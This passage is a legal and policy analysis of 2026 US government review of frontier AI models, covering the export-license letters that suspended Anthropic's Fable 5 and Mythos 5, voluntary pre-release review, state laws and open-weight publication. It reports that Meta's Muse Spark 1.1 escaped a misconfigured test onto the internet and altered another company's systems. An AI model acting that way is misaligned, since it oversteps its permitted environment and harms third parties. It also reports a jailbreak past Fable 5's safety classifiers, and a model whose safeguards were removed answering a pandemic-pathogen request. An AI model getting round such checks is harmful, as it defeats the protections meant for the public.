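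OpenAI cooperated but argued that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limit because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for later models. The delay lasted 13 days, which is short compared with the years regulators can take to review a new drug. OpenAI did not know on June 26 how long it would last, though, and a company with customers waiting has to plan for that uncertainty as well as the delay.

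### Who picks the partners

The partner list became contentious again on July 17, when CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a program called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays CNBC's account that the companies had previously made these decisions themselves. Anthropic had done so through Project Glasswing, its program for sharing Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. Both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

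The account rests on unnamed sources, and retellings differ on how far the administration has gone. Constantin writes that it is already dictating access, while Quartz (2026) reports that it is "moving to take control" through a body that would have authority over access. Quartz also calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. Section 2(d) of the order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and the developer and the government choose partners jointly under section 3. If officials were approving partners through Gold Eagle, they were going beyond the order's text, although a developer could still agree to it.

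### Is the review voluntary?

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval for the public launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the order's bar on mandatory licensing and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases, and that any testing or meeting with government experts was voluntary.

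Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, takes the opposite view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but says that together they do, citing the June letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's limited launch, the reported clearance of GPT-5.6 for public release and the unpublished framework. Conner thinks a program isn't really voluntary if the administration running it punishes companies that don't comply with its requests.

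Part of his worry is that, without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's release while letting a competitor go ahead. He does not claim that either has happened. He grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

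Others share Conner's criticism, including some who don't share his politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on June 26, called the order a de facto licensing regime and cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, told Nolan much the same in August.

The administration is right about the order itself, because a developer that releases a model without any review breaks no rule in section 3 and faces no penalty under it. Conner's argument depends instead on the government's power over exports, which section 5(a) left intact. BIS has linked that power to participation in the review, in a statement connected to the Fable 5 case. Because of the same power, HSF Kramer questions how voluntary cooperation like OpenAI's can be.

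But Conner goes beyond the evidence when he writes that the President determines the standards models must meet, since there is no public sign that GPT-5.6 had to meet any particular standard. The lack of a known standard may be worse for a developer than licensing, because a normal license has an application, criteria and a decision, and a company that fails can find out why. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that senators have asked the administration how it will classify models as national security risks and what appeal developers will have. The best evidence on whether the review is voluntary would be a developer that declined such a request and launched anyway. OpenAI agreed, so its case can't show what would have happened if it had refused.

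### State duties before deployment

The binding duties before a launch come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before or when deploying a new frontier model, a covered developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and their reports must summarize their risk assessments and what outside evaluators did. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to submit a model for testing or wait for approval.

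As first passed, New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace this ban with transparency duties modeled on California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws could still face a federal challenge. Ropes & Gray notes that President Trump directed agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI regulation. Neither that instruction nor Executive Order 14409, which does not address state rules, repeals a state law. A developer that completes the federal review in secret must still publish its California report by the day it deploys the model.

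## When a released model is put under an export license: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can complete government testing, launch its model and then learn that the model needs an export license, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. It loosened the requirement for some users two weeks later and withdrew it on June 30. The department acted through private letters to Anthropic, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the power to send the first one.

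### From launch to return

The US government and UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had also approved the deployment. Any such approval had no legal force, since no federal law required it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April, was an earlier model, although HSF Kramer treats it and Mythos 5 as the same model.

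Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on June 12. HSF Kramer writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Either way, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover.

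The license requirement applied to sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and disclosing them to a foreign person in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could apply for a license through BIS's online portal. The requirement would last until BIS changed or rescinded it in another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

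Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, including at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Some websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 came back on June 18 or 19, and some of them said it had new nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) published the story as fact, then withdrew it, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22.

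The first real change came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

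This exemption had a narrow legal effect, because Anthropic had never needed a license to serve a US company as long as no foreign employee used the model. Few large companies could guarantee that. The exemption covered the listed organizations' foreign employees and let Anthropic's own foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again.

Lutnick's third letter, on June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic restored it for the US organizations approved on June 26. Although the license requirement had ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

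### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick's June 12 letter named the risk that the rule requires but did not give the evidence for it, so press accounts of its reasons that seem to conflict can both be right. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic likewise said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

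In remarks quoted by Rozenshtein, former White House AI czar David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. He said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

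Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It accepted that the bypass worked but said that it exposed nothing dangerous. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It believed that Amazon's researchers had got past the classifiers only on requests within that margin and had not reached the model's harmful abilities. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, matched Fable 5 on what seems to be the most serious item in Amazon's report.

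Anthropic ran those comparisons and had a strong interest in this result. Still, the government could easily have repeated them, since the other models were available, and it has not published any comparison with a different result. If Anthropic's results are right, taking Fable 5 off the market did not keep these particular abilities from anyone.

The government has a better argument if its concern was that a more serious bypass might follow. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The two models differ in their safeguards, and one successful bypass, even a minor one, is some evidence that a worse one is possible. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Mayer Brown criticizes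 the letter's legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported capabilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. But the same argument would apply to any highly capable model, because no developer has perfect safeguards. Anthropic made this objection on June 12, writing that such a standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

It is also unclear how much chance Anthropic had to fix the problem first. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports Sacks. But Reuters' source says the administration first contacted Anthropic on June 12, the day of the letter, and Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence. If both are accurate, Anthropic had a few hours to decide, without written evidence, whether to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users.

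### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, a statutory provision on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license because of a risk involving foreign military intelligence.

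#### Section 4817

Section 4817(b)(1) allows "interim controls" and gives the example of informing a person that a license is required, so a letter is a proper way to use the power. But the power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) sets out how that technology must be identified. The President leads an ongoing process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and other agencies. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment.

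The House members who questioned Lutnick about this cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) as the source of the interagency and notice process. That provision covers a later step, choosing how strict the control should be. Under (b)(2), the Secretary may set the level of control in coordination with the Defense and State Departments and other agencies "as appropriate", and must consider which countries already face export restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what. Paragraph (b)(2) doesn't require public notice.

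The members' objection is strong, although their citation is off. There is no sign that the government had put Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were three days old, through the process in subsection (a). The department could argue that the process had identified a broader category of AI technology that includes them, but nobody has publicly pointed to one. It could also argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments. That is reasonable for emergencies, but the statute only makes the control interim. It does not say that the government can skip the identification.

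#### Section 744.22

Section 744.22(b) avoids this problem because it does not require the technology to be identified in advance. According to Mayer Brown, BIS can require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this choice of rule odd. The rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign person. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

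The letter was much broader than the rule. It barred Anthropic from giving the model to foreign persons without a license. That would include a British engineer at its San Francisco office, even though Britain is not on the rule's list and she may have no connection to any country that is.

The best defense of the letter is the risk of "diversion". An item can reach Chinese military intelligence through a customer in Brazil or Britain, and an account with a hosted model is easier to share than a machine tool. A rule that only stopped exports to China would not prevent this. The June 26 letter is consistent with this defense, since the department assessed "diversion risks" before it exempted the listed organizations.

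But if a general possibility of diversion justifies a license requirement for every foreign person, the rule's list of countries limits almost nothing, because nearly anything can be diverted from anywhere. The word "specific" also limits little if "specific exports" can mean all exports of a product to everyone. Nationality is also a poor guide to diversion through a shared account, because an American can share a password too. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had described the concern more narrowly, warning that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military-intelligence uses in Macau or in Country Group D:5 countries, which include China. It tied the license requirement to the exporter's knowledge of such a use.

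The department needed both worldwide reach and speed. Section 4817 has no fixed list of countries, and section 744.22(b) needs no interagency process, but citing both does not combine the reach of one with the speed of the other. The department still needs a single provision that supports the whole order, or a way to divide the order between the two, and the letter as reported contained neither.

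Both provisions also depend on the models being items subject to the EAR and on hosted access being an export, which the text of the regulations does not support well. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. This argument seems less promising, because Anthropic never gave the software to any of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5.

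Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. That answers the objection that a model isn't a physical thing, but not the objections about countries and procedure. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" facially plausible, but he wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter and its reliance on section 744.22 became widely known.

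Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was trying to control only the models' offensive cyber outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. The firm also points out that BIS could instead use a published holding category on the control list, 0Y521, to tell all developers which capabilities concern it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

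The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and a less capable model answers those instead.

Anthropic published a longer set of promises the same day:

- It will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards when a new model materially advances capabilities "in areas relevant to national security", and it will assign technical staff to help the evaluators.
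- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

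The first promise goes further than Executive Order 14409 because it sets no 30-day limit and because "areas relevant to national security" would naturally include biology and chemistry as well as cyber capabilities. Anthropic describes some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of testing with the government, so not every item should be counted as a concession. The scale for jailbreaks would also be useful to Anthropic, which had just lost two products in a dispute about how serious a jailbreak was.

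The public can't tell how far these promises overlap with the three commitments in the letter. This matters because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. If Anthropic took two weeks to report a misuse campaign, for example, the department could treat the delay as a breach, and the public couldn't check whether it was one.

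### The House members' questions and Kessler's testimony

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. No written reply is publicly known, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed several of the same points at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on July 14. The table lists the questions, as published by Rep. Liccardo's office, alongside what has since become public.

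| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| 1. Which legal authorities does the department rely on? | The letter cites sections 4817(b)(1) and 744.22(b). The members also asked about section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA. |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and notice process? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and that none was required. |
| 3. What is the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk? | No evidence has been published. |
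| 4. Which technical evaluations support the finding, and who did them? | Kessler pointed to CAISI. No evaluation has been published. |
| 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did they face the same standard? | Anthropic says that other models matched the results in Amazon's report. The department has published no comparison. |
| 6. When did officials first raise the concern with the developer? | On June 12, according to a source close to Anthropic. |
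| 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary pause or fix? | Sacks says that they did and that Anthropic refused. |
| 8–10. What are the criteria for rescinding the requirement, restoring access or granting a license? | None are public. The June 30 letter lists only Anthropic's commitments. |
| 11. Who decides whether to restore access? | Lutnick made the decisions announced on June 26 and June 30. |
| 12. Have other developers received such letters, and will there be a general rule? | No other letter about an AI model is publicly known. Kessler expects more rules. |

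In his answer on interagency review, Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but that for is-informed letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", as S&P Global quotes him. This is a good account of how BIS uses letters under rules such as section 744.22(b), but it does not address section 4817, which has an interagency process for identifying technologies that is separate from the review of license applications.

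When asked whether the letter had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm the call. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

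That fits poorly with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements do not contradict each other, since a very strong safeguard can still have a hole that worries officials. But if CAISI's assessment was the basis for the June 12 letter, its later praise for the same safeguards needs explaining. If it was not, Kessler's answer leaves open who evaluated the risk. Publishing even a short summary of CAISI's findings would settle this.

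According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler presented the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. Developers can't read those standards because the review framework is still private.

### How the letter puts pressure on voluntary review

Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer avoids the process in the order, and that companies now know this, according to S&P Global.

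Under the order alone, a developer that skips the review launches sooner and faces no penalty. After Kessler's statement, it also has to consider the chance of a letter after launch. A letter like Anthropic's restricts only foreign persons, but a provider that can't separate them from other users has to cut off everyone, and the restriction has no end date. A review of up to 30 days is a small burden by comparison, even for a company that thinks it pointless. Spencer Fane concludes that the voluntary framework is "coercive in practice".

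The threat works even if BIS never sends another letter, and a company's finances can make it stronger. When the June letter arrived, Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of roughly $1 trillion. Bove notes that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models would have created uncertainty about the sale.

Neither of the provisions that Lutnick cited allows BIS to require a license because a company refused a voluntary review. BIS would still have to find a risk of diversion to military intelligence, or use some other export rule. A letter sent to a company just because it stayed out of the review would be much easier to challenge than the one sent to Anthropic, and Kessler's remark would be useful evidence for the company. The government could reply that the risk is higher because it knows less about an unreviewed model. That argument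 would be plausible for a model with strong cyber capabilities, and it would be hard to disprove in court because the evidence would probably be classified.

But Anthropic's case weakens the threat, because the company cooperated before launch and still received the letter. A developer that expects cooperation to protect it will accept a delay more readily than one that expects to risk a letter either way. If BIS wants its power to encourage participation, it would have to promise companies that complete the review something in return, such as notice and time to fix a problem before BIS sends a letter. Neither the order nor Kessler's reported testimony includes such a promise.

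### Legion's lawsuit and other developers

An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, sued the government over the directive. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed the suit in Washington on June 23, asked the court to vacate the directive and indicated that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform".

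The main question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is whether the department exceeded its powers. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so Legion could not win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable. Its best arguments are probably those about hosted access and the list of countries. Legion also argues that Fable 5 is "informational material", which Congress exempted from control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This argument looks weaker, because Lutnick did not rely on that act, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the EAR have no equivalent limit.

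No ruling or settlement has been reported. The government can argue that the withdrawal, a week after Legion sued, left the court nothing to decide. Legion can respond that a defendant usually can't end a case by stopping something it remains free to resume, and that Lutnick expressly kept the right to do so. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the department's reading of its powers will remain untested until someone challenges another letter.

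HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation, and Anthropic got its models back in 18 days. But cooperation is easier for the company that receives the letter than for its customers, who had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane advises customers to seek contract terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including prompt notice, reduced fees and help moving to another model, because an 18-day shutdown falls between the short outages that providers usually compensate with credits and the long ones that let a customer terminate.

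According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Officials asked OpenAI for a limited launch but are not known to have sent it a letter. This is weak evidence that no letter exists, because these letters are private and the public learned of Anthropic's only when the company announced it.

Anthropic is the only company known to have received such a letter, which has led to suspicion that the administration was targeting it. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Just Security reports speculation that the letter was connected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restrictions. But the department that imposed them did so after a specific report from a credible partner, and withdrew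 them within three weeks. The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the department had answered the members' fifth question and shown that it had tested comparable models against the same standard.

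## Publishing open weights

Anthropic could obey the June letter because it controlled the servers that ran Fable 5. A developer that has published its weights cannot shut off access to them. The EAR also do not cover published software and technology, so a BIS letter about the weights would be useless. Export law can therefore restrict the weights only before they are published, and the government's new review reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

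### How publication removes weights from the EAR

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to do this, including putting it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference and posting it on a public website. The exclusion applies whether weights count as technology or software, and regardless of how capable the model is. BIS loses jurisdiction over published weights, so no list entry or end-use rule can reimpose a license requirement on them.

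Other countries have a similar rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export control lists, exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which again means available without restrictions on further dissemination. The AI Diffusion Rule took the same approach in exempting open weights.

Some models that people call "open" may not count as published under the EAR. In comments to the Commerce Department, Microsoft wrote that a model "must be freely and publicly available without limitation on distribution" to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). Many open-weight licenses contain some limits. The Wassenaar definition specifies that copyright restrictions do not take software out of the public domain, which suggests that a license can require credit to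 the developer without affecting the model's status. Limits on who may have the weights are more likely to affect it. If a developer blocks downloads from China as a precaution, or approves each applicant by hand, it may not have published the weights at all, and they would stay subject to the EAR, unlike weights released to everyone.

### Before, during and after publication

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model on October 1. In September, it wants to send the weights to a Chinese cloud provider so that the provider can offer the model from the first day. The provider is on the Entity List, and its entry requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, so the company needs a license even though its weights are EAR99. Once the company posts the weights on October 1, the provider can download them without anyone's permission.

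The company's plan to publish doesn't help it in September, because the exclusion covers only what someone has already made available. BIS makes a narrow exception for work on its way to publication, which lets people submit a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, and to organizers of open conferences, if they intend the material to become public once accepted. The exception doesn't cover sharing with a cloud provider that is preparing to sell access.

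#### Does posting need permission?

The EAR don't require permission to publish most software. Section 734.7 lists internet posting as a form of publishing, and its exclusion for published software doesn't depend on prior approval.

BIS has a special definition of export for encryption software. It includes making the software available for transfer abroad, such as by posting it on a website, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer. BIS has no such definition for model weights. The encryption definition suggests that posting a file is not always an export, because BIS would otherwise have had little need for it.

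Under section 742.15(b) of the EAR, even encryption source code falls outside the regulations once it is publicly available and its developer has notified BIS. Since 2021, only code that uses non-standard cryptography has required this notice. The developer emails the web address or a copy of the code to BIS and to a coordinator at the NSA, and does not have to wait for an answer. A similar rule for weights would give the government notice of upcoming releases but no power to stop them.

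Section 734.7 also has a stricter exception, which BIS added in 2020. Certain computer files for making guns remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or similar machine can use them directly. These files are a closer comparison for weights than encryption source code is, since people value both gun files and weights mainly for what a machine can do with them. The rule also shows that BIS can keep control of something published on the internet, at least on paper, but that it does so by writing an exception, and there is none for weights.

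A developer would be in a harder position if the letter arrived before publication. The weights would still be subject to the EAR, and BIS could require a license to send them to any foreign person, as it did with Fable 5. The developer could argue that BIS loses jurisdiction once the weights are public, and that every download happens after that point. This argument fits the text of section 734.7, but it depends entirely on what happens at the instant of posting, and the developer would risk criminal penalties by testing it. The facts would also favor the government more than they did in June, because anyone can download an open model, while BIS had to infer that military-intelligence users might get access to a hosted one. The legal objections to the June letter would still apply.

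### Open weights and the August framework

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 5, 2026) reports that the new federal framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) interprets the exemption as covering Chinese models too. Both accounts rely on people's descriptions of an unpublished document. Executive Order 14409 has no such exemption.

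The companies most affected by the framework can't easily check its terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. More than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published. Until it is, an open-weight developer can't be sure that it is exempt, or find out what happens if it offers a model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights a month later.

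An outside testing company misconfigured the environment for a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test the new version less rigorously. Under the reported definition, though, the government would review a sufficiently capable closed version of Muse Spark but not an open one with the same abilities.

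The framework therefore provides for review of hosted models, which providers can monitor and withdraw after launch, but not of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once the weights are published.

In July, the UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). With that lag, a closed model that officials reviewed in January would have an open equivalent between May and August, and the open model would not need government testing before release. Trusted partners can still use those months to fix flaws found with the closed model, leaving fewer to exploit when the open one arrives.

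State law covers part of the gap, because California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights and its transparency report is still due.

### The case for the exemption and the case against

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign originally opposed a different proposal. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare, a national security law site, reported in September that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but a review is much less restrictive than a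 ban.

The economic argument against restricting open models is that startups and other businesses can adapt them cheaply and run them without depending on a large laboratory. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a security argument, favoring a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. This answers the complaint that openness helps only attackers, but it counts against government review before publication only if the review would discourage developers from publishing. The review might discourage small developers, because the framework requires secure facilities and access logs.

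Some people also argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so criminals would not be using the model that officials tested. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is weak because a closed provider can detect a suspicious fine-tuning job and refuse it. A better reply is that officials can test models with the safeguards removed, as CAISI does. For an open model, that test matters most, and the developer can use the result when deciding whether to publish the weights.

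MacCarthy also describes an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model produced an answer, but MacCarthy does not report whether it would have worked. The example is therefore better evidence that safeguards can be removed than that the model was dangerous. A proper test before publication would have to measure how dangerous the model is.

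A more serious objection to ending the exemption is that it might change little. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers don't need to submit anything to Washington. MacCarthy would make compliance with US safety protocols a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would require a mandatory system, which Executive Order 14409 does not authorize. If a voluntary system included open-weight models, it would mostly review American ones, and users could still download Chinese ones that had not been reviewed. Review would still be worthwhile for an American model that was the first open one to reach some dangerous capability, because users could not download an equivalent elsewhere.

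### What export controls can still reach

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. His argument follows from the limits of section 734.7, which exempts the published file but not everything people need to use it.

Computing power is the most obvious of these things. The largest open models need specialized chips, which remain subject to the EAR even when the weights circulate freely. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones, which also favors controlling the chips. But chip controls do nothing about open models small enough to run on a personal device.

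Private modifications of open models can also be subject to the EAR. If a company in the United States fine-tunes an open model to write attack code and does not publish the new weights, those weights are subject to the EAR and might fall under ECCN 4D004, the intrusion-software entry. Section 744.6 can also require a license for assistance. It restricts how Americans may support military-intelligence users in certain countries, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. An American engineer who helped Chinese military intelligence set up an open model could therefore break the rules without sending it any weights.

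MacCarthy would also restrict hosting. Most people get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all of these companies. He accepts that determined criminals would find copies elsewhere but thinks a ban would drive the models out of ordinary use, as bans have done with other illegal goods. The reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, believes a ban would stop only legitimate American users, since weights spread worldwide "in minutes". Both can be right, because a ban would reduce casual misuse but would probably do little against a foreign intelligence service, the user that export controls are mainly meant to stop.

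BIS could not impose such a ban under its present rules, because published weights aren't subject to the EAR. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions on Chinese developers are possible, but the usual sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and the argument for applying that exemption is stronger for published weights than for a hosted service like Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay describes an executive order on foreign technology as a poor basis for the June letter because the order targets imports. The order would be a better basis for restricting Chinese weights for the same reason.

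Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List restricts what others may send to the company, such as chips, but doesn't stop an American from downloading weights that the company has published. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies, while Beijing was considering export limits of its own.

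Few export specialists defend controls on published model weights. An essay in Just Security points out that such controls would require developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging open models one by one.

### The First Amendment and the encryption cases

If Congress or BIS required a license to publish weights, developers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

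Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The panel objected that officials had no clear criteria or firm deadline and that applicants could not get a prompt court ruling. It stressed that it was not treating all software as expression.

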